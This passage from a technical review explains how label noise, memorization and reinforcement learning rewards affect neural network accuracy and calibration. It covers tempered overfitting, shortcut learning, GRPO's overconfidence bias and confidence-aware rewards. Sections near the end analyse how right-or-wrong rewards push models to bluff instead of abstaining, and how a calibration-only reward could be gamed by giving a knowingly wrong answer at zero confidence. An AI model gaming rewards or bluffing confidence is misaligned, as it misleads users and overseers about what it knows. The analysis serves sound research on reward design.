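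A network trained on a mix of correct and incorrect labels learns the shared patterns first. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, reports that accuracy on held-out data is high early in training and then falls quickly as the network memorizes the wrong labels. Early on, the wrong labels pull the network in inconsistent directions that largely cancel out, while the correct labels of a class all pull the same way.

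A developer can therefore stop training before most of the memorization happens. Arpit and colleagues also found that well-tuned regularization, such as dropout (switching off random units during training), can hinder memorization of noise without hurting performance on real data. But regularization doesn't always prevent memorization, since Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network still matched about 90% of the random labels with its regularizers turned on.

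### When fitting the noise does harm

A model that has memorized wrong labels may still predict well on new cases. Suppose 20% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped and a model fits them all. If the model copies the label of the most similar training example, it will predict the wrong class for about 20% of new cases, even when the true classes are easy to tell apart. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, meaning that the noise does lasting but limited damage to accuracy. In benign overfitting, the model fits the same wrong labels but loses very little accuracy on new cases.

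The difference depends partly on how much room the model has to store the exceptions. For example, a linear model might have 3,000 irrelevant input features, each independent and random with a variance of 1. To memorize one flipped label, the model can add a small multiple β of that example's irrelevant features to its weights, which shifts the example's own score by about 3,000β. A new example's irrelevant features are unrelated to these, so its score shifts by a random amount of about √3,000 β, or 55β. After the model memorizes 200 labels this way, the random shifts add up to about 775β, a quarter of the shift needed to memorize one label. With three million irrelevant features, that fraction would be under 1%, and predictions on new examples would barely change.

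Proofs of benign overfitting require similar conditions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for linear classifiers with flipped labels. The features must have enough total variance for the number of examples, and the signal separating the classes must be stronger as the flip rate approaches one half. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all the results for neural networks assume far more dimensions than data points, and studies the harm overfitting does when the dimension is fixed, which is often more realistic. *Deep lifts* (2026), a theoretical paper on networks that fit their data exactly, finds tempered overfitting. Its bound on the remaining error is roughly proportional to the share of corrupted labels, and it cites experiments by Mallinar and colleagues in which tempered overfitting was typical.

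### Overconfidence

After a network has fitted every training label, it can still lower its log loss by becoming more confident. Suppose again that 20% of the labels are flipped. Raising the network's confidence in each training label from 99% to 99.9% cuts its training loss from 0.010 to 0.001 nats. On fresh labels from the same process, the same change raises its expected loss from 0.93 to 1.38 nats, even if its accuracy reaches the 80% ceiling. The lowest possible expected loss on those labels is 0.50 nats.

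Whether such a network is also overconfident about the truth depends on the source of the noise. If a biopsy result depends partly on chance, the fresh labels are the truth, and a confidence of 99% is 19 points too high. If a clerk miscopied the results and the overfitting is benign, the network's near-certainty is justified because it predicts the true class nearly every time. If the overfitting is tempered, the network is overconfident in both cases.

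*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) drew attention to overconfidence in deep networks. It found that calibration and probabilistic error could worsen while classification error was still falling, and that a network's capacity, normalization and regularization strongly affected its calibration.

Their main remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number, T, chosen on a validation set. Lowering a two-class network's confidence from 99% to 80% takes a T of about 3.3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that this leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so it cannot reduce accuracy. It also cannot undo memorization, because the network still gives the same answers.

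Recent experiments on label noise have found calibration errors in different directions. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), which presents a system for automated research, includes an AI-written paper reporting that expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 rose to as much as 0.35 when the label errors were asymmetric (more likely between some classes than others). *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reprints the paper's conclusion that label noise makes predictions overconfident. This evidence is weak. Both works print human reviewers' comments alongside the text. One comment calls the description of the main figure inaccurate, and another notes that a figure is missing the results for temperature scaling.

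A more carefully documented experiment, in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026), found the opposite. Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several named options. They flipped some of the 2,818 training labels and tested the model on 1,065 items with unflipped labels.

| Training labels flipped | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
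|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| 10%, to a random option | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| 20%, to a random option | 83.5% | 71.2% |
| 40%, to a random option | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| 20%, to an easily confused option | 79.4% | 72.2% |

The model was overconfident after training on unflipped labels and underconfident after training on flipped ones, but its confidence roughly fit the labels it was trained on. With 20% random flips, a model that picks the intended option 83.5% of the time would match between 67% and 70% of labels with the same noise, close to its stated confidence of 71%.

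Two features of the training help explain this. The model trained for only four passes over the data, probably too few to memorize many of the flipped labels. The trainer also adjusted the model's confidence on a held-out part of the corrupted data, so a correct answer counted as an error whenever its label had been flipped. Khan and Misri did not separate the effect of this adjustment from the direct effect of the wrong labels, and they ran each noise level only once.

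Another comparison varies the training pressure while keeping the data fixed. With 143 unflipped examples, one model received 12 updates and another received about 160, as many as in training on the full dataset. The longer run gained 1.9 points of accuracy, which is within the range of chance, but its ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. With 564 examples, ECE rose from 5.3% to 13.1% for a similar gain in accuracy. Overconfidence is the likely cause, since the models trained on the full unflipped data were overconfident too. Extra passes can therefore damage calibration while adding little or no accuracy, but these runs don't show that a noise ceiling is responsible, because the models were still well below it.

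Correcting confidence is harder when the validation labels are noisy as well. With 20% of the labels flipped between two classes, temperature scaling would lower even a perfect classifier's confidence to 80%. A developer who knows the flip rate can calculate true accuracy, c, from measured accuracy, which equals 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c). A measured 74% therefore corresponds to a true 90%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies this idea to many classes. During training, its method estimates how often each true class receives each recorded label, then uses those estimates to calibrate the network on a noisy validation set.

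### Larger models and shortcuts

Fitting every label can also change which features a model relies on. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two image datasets that contain a shortcut. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and most blond people in the set are women. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. The researchers measured the error on the worst group, the combination of label and shortcut with the highest error, such as blond men or waterbirds on land.

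The experiments varied model size and held the data fixed. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks had no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while the models with no training errors had errors of at least 42.4%. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets. The large models had learned patterns that worked for the common groups and memorized the exceptions.

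Sagawa and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, where the ceiling can be calculated. They generated 3,000 examples with 100 weak but genuine features and 100 clear features that revealed a shortcut. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of the examples. A model using only the genuine features can be right at most about 84% of the time, so it would have to memorize about 480 examples to reach 100% accuracy in training. A model that followed the shortcut would have to memorize only 300. Small models had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and very large ones about 55%.

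Two changes to the artificial data removed the harm. The largest models did best on the worst group when the researchers replaced the shortcut features with noise, and also when they made the groups equal in size, so that the shortcut no longer predicted the label. A large model could still memorize examples in both cases, but no shortcut reduced how many it had to memorize.

This also explains why giving the rare groups more weight did not protect the large models. Once a model has fitted every example, its loss on the rare ones is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by a large weight changes little. Discarding most of the common groups' examples worked better. With 900 examples that follow the shortcut and 100 that don't, discarding 800 of the 900 leaves a set in which the shortcut fails half the time.

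### How label noise can favor a shortcut

In the artificial data, the shortcut predicted the recorded labels better than the real features did. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) analyzes a setting that looks safer. The real feature determines the true label perfectly, the shortcut agrees with the true label in a share γ of examples, and random flips corrupt a share η of the labels. As long as η is below one half, the real feature predicts the recorded labels better than the shortcut does.

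A model that follows the real feature must memorize only the flipped examples, a share η of the data. A model that follows the shortcut has two kinds of exceptions. In a share (1 − γ)(1 − η) of the data, the shortcut is wrong and the label is correct. In a share γη, the shortcut is right and the label is flipped. When the shortcut is wrong and the label is flipped too, the errors cancel and there is nothing to memorize. The difference between the two models is

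(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη − η = (1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

For 1,000 examples and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the numbers are:

| Flip rate η | Memorized with the real feature | Memorized with the shortcut | Saved by the real feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 420 | 20 |

Using the real feature always reduces the amount of memorization needed, but noise makes the reduction smaller. The model can then favor the shortcut if it is simpler to use. In Qiao and Low's linear model, a solution is simpler if its weights have a smaller norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest norm. Thousands of irrelevant features let the model memorize any example, and each memorized example adds about the same amount, C, to the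 squared norm.

Their theorem compares two complete solutions. One uses the real feature and memorizes its exceptions, and the other does the same with the shortcut. Let R be the squared norm of the weights on the real feature, S the squared norm of those on the shortcut, and n the number of examples. With high probability, the shortcut solution has the smaller norm (or an equal one) if

R − S ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

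Suppose that the real feature is harder to use and that R exceeds S by 30C. With the 1,000 examples above and no noise, using the real feature reduces memorization by 100C, so its solution has the smaller norm. At a flip rate of 0.25 the reduction is 50C, which is still more than 30C. At 0.4 it is only 20C, so the shortcut solution has the smaller norm. The two norms are equal at a flip rate of 0.35. With 10,000 examples, the reduction at a flip rate of 0.4 would be 200C, well above 30C, so in this model more data protects against the shortcut.

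The shortcut has an advantage only when training continues past the noise ceiling. Without memorization, the real feature scores 75% on the recorded labels at a flip rate of 0.25, and the shortcut scores 70%. A developer who stopped there would prefer the model that uses the real feature. To reach 100%, both models must memorize hundreds of examples, and the choice between them can then depend on which is simpler.

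The theorem applies only to linear models, assumes that the shortcut is at least as simple as the real feature, and compares only two pure solutions. Qiao and Low acknowledge that a mixture of both features probably has an even smaller norm, so the result predicts only that the model won't rely on the real feature alone, and the model may still use that feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task that no linear model can solve. It proves that the shortcut comes to dominate when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible, which corresponds to γ approaching 1.

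A model can also fit every label without relying on the shortcut. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, prove that a training loss that requires a larger margin for rare groups can keep the worst-group error low in a linear model, even when the model fits corrupted labels. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, the model must place the rare examples about nine times as far from the decision boundary. The proof assumes that the data has far more dimensions than examples and that the real features are at least as strong as the shortcut. The developer must also know each training example's group.

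### Tests of the theorem

Qiao and Low first tested their theorem on artificial data with 1,000 examples and a shortcut that was right 99% of the time. Only about ten examples contradicted the shortcut, so at a flip rate of 0.25, a model using the real feature would have to memorize only about five fewer examples than one using the shortcut. Without noise, the model classified this rare group almost perfectly. As they added noise, errors on the rare group rose much faster than on the common one. The shortcut solution had the larger norm without noise but tended to have the smaller one as the noise grew. Adding more data reduced the errors on both groups.

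Another experiment used colored images of handwritten digits. Color matched the label about 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. The comparison included two methods, IRM and V-REx, that use data from several environments and penalize patterns that don't hold equally well in all of them. Both also resist memorization. In IRM, for instance, the penalty can reverse the training signal once the model becomes very confident about an example. With little label noise, standard training did about as well as these methods. With more noise, its accuracy fell much faster, and it memorized more of the flipped labels.

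Training length also mattered. After 5,000 steps, Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, did almost as well as IRM and V-REx. In a 20,000-step run with 25% of the labels flipped, Group DRO and standard training both memorized the noise, while IRM and V-REx largely avoided this.

The results on real images are much less clear. Qiao and Low started from a network already trained on ImageNet, flipped 10% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, and measured accuracy on the worst group. They also made a variant of each dataset, marked "+" in the table, in which the environments reveal less about the groups.

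| Dataset | Standard training, 0% → 10% flipped | IRM, 0% → 10% | V-REx, 0% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 → 61.4 | 87.0 → 58.8 | 87.4 → 59.2 |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 → 64.6 | 78.5 → 63.3 | 78.3 → 66.6 |
| CelebA | 88.1 → 63.1 | 88.0 → 59.3 | 89.3 → 60.2 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 → 65.4 | 75.4 → 62.4 | 73.9 → 69.9 |

Label noise badly hurt performance on the worst group in most cases, as the theorem suggests. But if memorization had pushed the models towards the shortcut, noise should have hurt the methods that resist memorization, such as IRM and V-REx, less than standard training. IRM did worse than standard training on all four noisy datasets, and V-REx did better on only two. On four other datasets, in which the test images come from a new setting such as a different camera location, noise hurt all the methods about equally. The best results there came from Mixup, which trains on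 blends of two examples. Qiao and Low find no clear evidence that robustness to noise improves results on real data.

They suggest several reasons. A network that starts with good features needs fewer training steps, which leaves less time for memorization, and they saw less memorization on Waterbirds even with a strong shortcut. The shortcut may be no simpler than the real feature. For example, a person's gender may be harder to recognize in a photograph than blond hair. Finally, the environments in the "+" datasets differed too little for IRM and V-REx to identify the shortcut. The first two are reasons to think the theorem's conditions may often fail in practice, while the last concerns the remedies.

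The drop in worst-group accuracy may also have a simpler cause, which is that mislabeled images can outnumber correctly labeled ones in a small group. If 1% of the training images show blond men and 40% show men with other hair colors, flipping 10% of the labels creates 40 men mislabeled as blond for every 9 blond men labeled correctly. The training data then provide much poorer evidence about blond men, whether or not the network memorizes anything.

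### Label noise as a remedy

In one set of experiments, adding label noise made models rely less on shortcuts. Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, flipped labels at random and redrew the flips for every batch, so the same image could have a correct label on one pass and a wrong one on the next. Flipping 20% of the labels raised accuracy for the worst group in CelebA's hair-color task from 53.2% to 66.9%, while average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.8%. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 59.6% to 73.8% in recognizing pale skin, but hardly changed in recognizing smiles, where the model had shown little bias without the noise.

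The benefit was smaller on Waterbirds, where label noise raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 58.2% with standard training but lowered it from 72.4% to 70.6% with Group DRO. In the hair-color task, worst-group accuracy was highest at a 20% flip rate (66.9%), compared with 65.7% at 10% and 60.6% at 40%. The information about gender in the features kept falling as the noise increased, even at 40%.

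Qiao and Low's count helps to explain why noise redrawn on every pass needn't do the same harm as fixed noise. A model can't memorize flips that keep changing, so the best it can do is predict the true label with about 80% confidence. With 1,000 examples and a shortcut that works on 90% of them, a model that follows the real feature has nothing to memorize, while one that follows the shortcut still has to memorize 100 exceptions. The real feature keeps its full advantage at any flip rate below one half.

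This doesn't explain why redrawn noise did better than no noise. Seo and colleagues argue that noise weakens the label's link to the shortcut more than its link to the real feature. They also suggest that noise has an effect similar to averaging many models. The noise may also limit the model's confidence, and with it the reward for fitting the last few examples.

The two papers report opposite effects on the same task. At a flip rate of 10%, Qiao and Low found that fixed noise lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 88.1% to 63.1%, while Seo and colleagues found that redrawn noise raised it from 53.2% to 65.7%. The starting points differ because Qiao and Low gave their models information about the groups. The networks and training procedures also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would train the same network with fixed and redrawn flips at the same rate.

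### Noise concentrated in small groups

Many methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts look for training examples with a high loss, assuming that these contradict the shortcut. Label noise undermines this assumption because mislabeled examples can also have a high loss. Suppose a shortcut gives the correct answer for 90% of 1,000 examples. Without noise, a model that follows the shortcut gets 100 examples wrong, and all of them contradict the shortcut. If 10% of the labels are flipped, it gets 180 wrong, and half of these are examples where the shortcut is correct but the label is not. At a flip rate of 25%, it gets 300 wrong, of which 225 are mislabeled, so a method that gives these examples more weight mostly trains the model on incorrect labels.

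Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much label noise lowers worst-group accuracy in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. When they flipped 30% of the labels in Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. KNN-RAD, which first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbors, fell from 91.0% to 68.9%. Their own method, POTER, fell from 90.9% to 85.3%. With the same amount of noise on CelebA, Group DRO reached 54.8%, KNN-RAD 70.2% and POTER 78.2%.

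The researchers then flipped labels only in the rare groups, which makes the label errors systematic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples contradict the shortcut and 60 of those have the wrong label, for an overall error rate of only 6%. The shortcut now agrees with 960 of the recorded labels, while the real feature agrees with only 940. A model that follows the shortcut will therefore outscore one that always names the true class, without memorizing anything, including on new data with the same errors.

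As the rate of flipped labels in the rare groups of Waterbirds rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Comparing an example with its neighbors can turn a correct label into a wrong one when most of those neighbors are mislabeled. On CelebA, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 63.7%. At the 60% flip rate, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA.

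POTER compares each training image with validation images that have the same label and come mainly from the rare groups, then gives more weight to close matches, rather than using the training loss to choose examples. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" looks unlike the waterbirds on land in the validation set, so it gets little weight. The method therefore depends on a small set of images with correct labels and known groups. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when that set contains no examples of a rare group.

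## Reinforcement learning on outcomes that are partly chance

Unlike a classifier that memorizes flipped labels, a policy that forecasts chance events can't memorize the outcomes if it sees only a general description that many cases share. The training method can still make it overconfident.

### Forecasting with known probabilities

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of a "yes", chosen at random between 0 and 1, and each answer was drawn at random using that probability. In place of a language model, they trained a table that held, for each category, the probability of giving each of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%. It saw only the category, so it couldn't memorize individual answers. The reward was log loss with the sign reversed, so forecasts that matched the category's true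 probability earned the highest reward on average.

The model was trained with GRPO and with three alternatives, none of which divides by a standard deviation. The first is GRPO without its division by the group's standard deviation. The second, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. The third, PPO, trains a second model to predict the expected reward and compares each response's reward with that prediction.

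They then repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on data from real biological experiments. Other researchers had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the cells responded. The model had to state the probability that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The effect was strong in half of the cases, and the test used genes absent from the training set.

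| Training method | Synthetic questions: ECE | Accuracy | Gene experiments: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

If the category probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise ceiling for accuracy on the synthetic questions averages 75%, and all four methods reached it. The best possible log loss averages 0.50 nats. GRPO's policy ended up forecasting 99% for every category above one half and 1% for every category below it. It was therefore wrong a quarter of the time at 99% confidence, which explains the ECE of 0.24 and implies a log loss of about 1.16 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that always forecasts 50%.

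GRPO therefore made the policy worse on the score it was supposed to improve. In the gene experiments, too, GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early in training, so a developer who watched that reward instead of accuracy could have stopped training in time.

### Why the division causes overconfidence

All the forecasts in a GRPO group concern the same event, so they share one outcome. Suppose again that 80% of biopsies come back positive, and that half of a group's forecasts are 80% and half are 90%. If the biopsy is positive, the reward for a 90% forecast is 0.12 higher than for an 80% forecast (ln 0.9 − ln 0.8). If it is negative, the reward is 0.69 lower (ln 0.1 − ln 0.2). The average difference is 0.8 × 0.118 − 0.2 × 0.693 = −0.04, so training on the plain rewards favors the honest 80% forecast.

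Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in size. When two forecasts are equally common, the standard deviation is half the gap between their rewards, so the better forecast has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap. The 90% forecast gets +1 for the 80% of biopsies that are positive and −1 for the rest, an average of +0.6, so GRPO reinforces it. The same calculation favors 99% over 90%. The large penalty for a confident mistake normally deters a forecaster from overstating its confidence, but after the division it counts no more than the small gain from a confident success.

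Real groups contain more than two different forecasts, and Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation for the general case. Let p be the true probability of a positive outcome, and let r₁ and r₀ be a forecast's rewards for a positive and a negative outcome. The averages of these rewards over the policy's forecasts are μ₁ and μ₀, and their typical standard deviations within a group are σ₁ and σ₀. Then

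average GRPO advantage ≈ p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀.

Without σ₁ and σ₀, this expression is the true advantage. When most forecasts are above 50%, rewards vary more after a negative outcome, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁. Dividing by the larger σ₀ shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups, the division has the same effect as training on the wrong probabilities. The policy moves towards a target found by dividing each outcome's true probability by that outcome's σ and rescaling the results to add up to one. If the true probability is 80% and all the forecasts are close to it, rewards vary four times as much after a negative outcome as after a positive one. The target odds are then 0.8 to 0.2/4, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the same calculation gives a target of 64 to 1, or 98.5%. Each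 step multiplies the odds by four, so the policy keeps moving towards the highest forecast available.

The calculation gives the same answer for any smooth proper scoring rule, as long as the forecasts in a group are close together. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they computed the advantages for the Brier score. Changing the scoring rule is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

Removing the division fixes the problem. Subtracting the group's mean only multiplies the true average advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. For a group of four, every average advantage is three quarters of its true value, so the policy learns a little more slowly but in the right direction.

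Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause of the overconfidence. PPO and GRPO both clip updates, which limits how far the policy can move on one batch of responses. In the synthetic experiment, ECE stayed below 0.01 for the methods without the division, even with very strict clipping. The overconfidence came from a biased estimate of which forecasts were better. Chance alone didn't cause it, since all four methods used the same chance outcomes and the same reward.

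With more than two outcomes, the bias can also make forecasts less confident or make them favor the wrong outcome. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviations of their rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The distorted target is then 33%, 40% and 27%, which ranks the second outcome above the most likely one.

### Forecasters trained on real events

Several groups have since trained language models to forecast news events, mostly without the division. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The model saw only information published before a cutoff date. On 965 new questions, training with the log score lowered ECE from 0.110 to 0.043, and training with the Brier score lowered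 it to 0.057.

The Brier score improved from 0.186 to about 0.165 in both cases. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a model that always forecast 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Nobody knows the ceiling for such questions, so the remaining error could come from chance, missing information or poor judgment.

Turtel and colleagues also tried three other strictly proper scoring rules. One of them, which mainly penalizes errors near 50%, lowered ECE only to 0.095. All five rules give honest forecasts the best average score, but they differ in how strongly they correct particular mistakes, and 200 training steps weren't enough to remove the differences. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration after limited training. In this five-rule comparison, each rule had only one training run, so some of the differences may be luck.

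Ye and colleagues trained an agent that also had to find its own evidence. They used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, and 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent forecast each event on several dates and could search only the news articles available by each date. On later events, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score (on the scale from 0 to 2) improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Restoring the division by the standard deviation made the probability scores worse but left accuracy about the same, as in the gene experiments.

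They divide a forecasting agent's shortfall into an information gap, which comes from failing to find relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, which comes from stating a probability that the evidence doesn't support. Training narrowed both gaps. An agent that searches better can therefore beat a ceiling estimated from a fixed set of articles without gaming.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes training with GRPO on live events, using a negative Brier score as the reward, and reports that forecasts improved over successive days. It is less clear how much of the improvement in calibration requires reinforcement learning. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing reinforcement learning with a separate calibration step that uses the same data, model and computing budget. These studies also don't vary how hard developers push for a score above the ceiling,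 so they test whether training on chance outcomes causes overconfidence, but not whether an unreachable target does.

### Rewards that ignore confidence

Most RLVR rewards depend only on whether the answer is right. Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, and its best guess has a 5% chance of being correct. Guessing earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice for a model that has any chance of being right. It also finds that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who select models by these scores therefore favor guessing even if the training reward doesn't.

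Guessing doesn't take a model past the noise ceiling, because the ceiling on accuracy already accounts for guessing. In the hospital example, a model reaches 80% only if it answers "positive" for every patient. A model can therefore learn to bluff even when its training target is realistic.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so abstaining is better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives a small reward for "I don't know". With a reward of 0.3, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 30%. The paper reports that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong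 answers without severely reducing accuracy, especially in larger models.

A model can guess without being overconfident, for example by giving a date and adding that it is only 5% sure. But as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, a right-or-wrong reward doesn't distinguish a cautious guess from a confident error, so stated confidence can drift in either direction without affecting the reward.

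The reward does directly affect another measure of confidence, the probability that the policy gives to its own answer. For the hospital's patients, the expected reward is highest when the policy answers "positive" with a probability of 100%. That probability is 20 points too high if it is read as a forecast.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that RLVR leads to overconfidence. They prove that a policy can maximize the reward by putting all of its probability on a single correct response. However, a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much, so the reward doesn't require this collapse. The collapse also becomes overconfidence only when the policy is equally certain on new questions that it gets wrong.

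When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, its average confidence on a 2024 competition, measured by the probabilities it gave its own words, rose from about 88% to over 98%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also tested confidence before and after RLVR. The table shows the results for confidence that the models state in words.

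| Study | Test questions | Accuracy, before → after RLVR | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| | Other tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, trained on mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 |
| | Other tasks | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Ma and colleagues, trained on mathematics | Mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 |
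| Wang and colleagues, trained on mathematics | Mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 |
| | Other tasks | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 |

Calibration improved on the kind of task used in training and got worse on other tasks. These models were overconfident throughout, so their average confidence roughly equals their accuracy plus their ECE. For the model trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, average confidence estimated this way rose from about 93% to 100% on both kinds of task. Accuracy rose even more on HotpotQA, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it hardly changed on other tasks, so the gap there widened.

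After training, this model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 50% of the time (counting ties as half). That fits the definition of calibration collapse. But the figure was only 54% before training, so RLVR can't have caused most of the problem. Damani and colleagues also hadn't trained the model to state its confidence, and obtained it by adding a sentence to the end of each response. Division by the standard deviation can't explain the result either, because they had removed that step.

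Ma and colleagues present stronger evidence of harm, but it depends on how confidence is measured. They calculate a version of ECE that counts only groups of predictions in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for confidence based on word probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By their formula, this error can't exceed ECE, but many of the reported values do, so they probably calculated it differently.

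### Adding a penalty for miscalibration

Damani and colleagues make the reward depend on stated confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 − (q − 0.6)². Stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.20.

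The model still earns more reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right. If its answer has probability p of being right and it states that confidence correctly, it earns p² on average, so raising p from 60% to 70% increases the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states the correct confidence.

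Rewarding calibration alone would encourage gaming. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect Brier score of zero, whereas an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive under the Brier score, but not under log loss. Under log loss, the honest 60% answer earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer still earns zero. The wrong answer earns more whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that the problem arises because log loss has no upper limit, and that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids it if the reward for correctness is large enough.

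The RLCR experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. A third of the HotpotQA training questions were missing one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third were missing both, so a model that could only read the remaining text would have to guess at many answers. Compared with ordinary RLVR, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On mathematics, it lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. For the HotpotQA model, ECE on other tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement, but calibration was still poor.

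Most of the improvement on HotpotQA was also possible without changing the reward. A separate model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On other tasks its ECE was 0.24, slightly worse than RLCR's. Prompting the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

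Ma and colleagues argue that rewards such as RLCR's force a trade-off. In their experiments, RLCR lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 competition and from 32.0% to 26.7% on a programming benchmark. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop there is about two problems, but RLCR also did worse than GRPO on most of their other tests.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They prove that the direction that improves accuracy conflicts with the direction that improves calibration when a model is overconfident overall but its more confident responses are more often right. A training step can then reduce the model's average confidence by making confident responses less common, which also removes correct answers.

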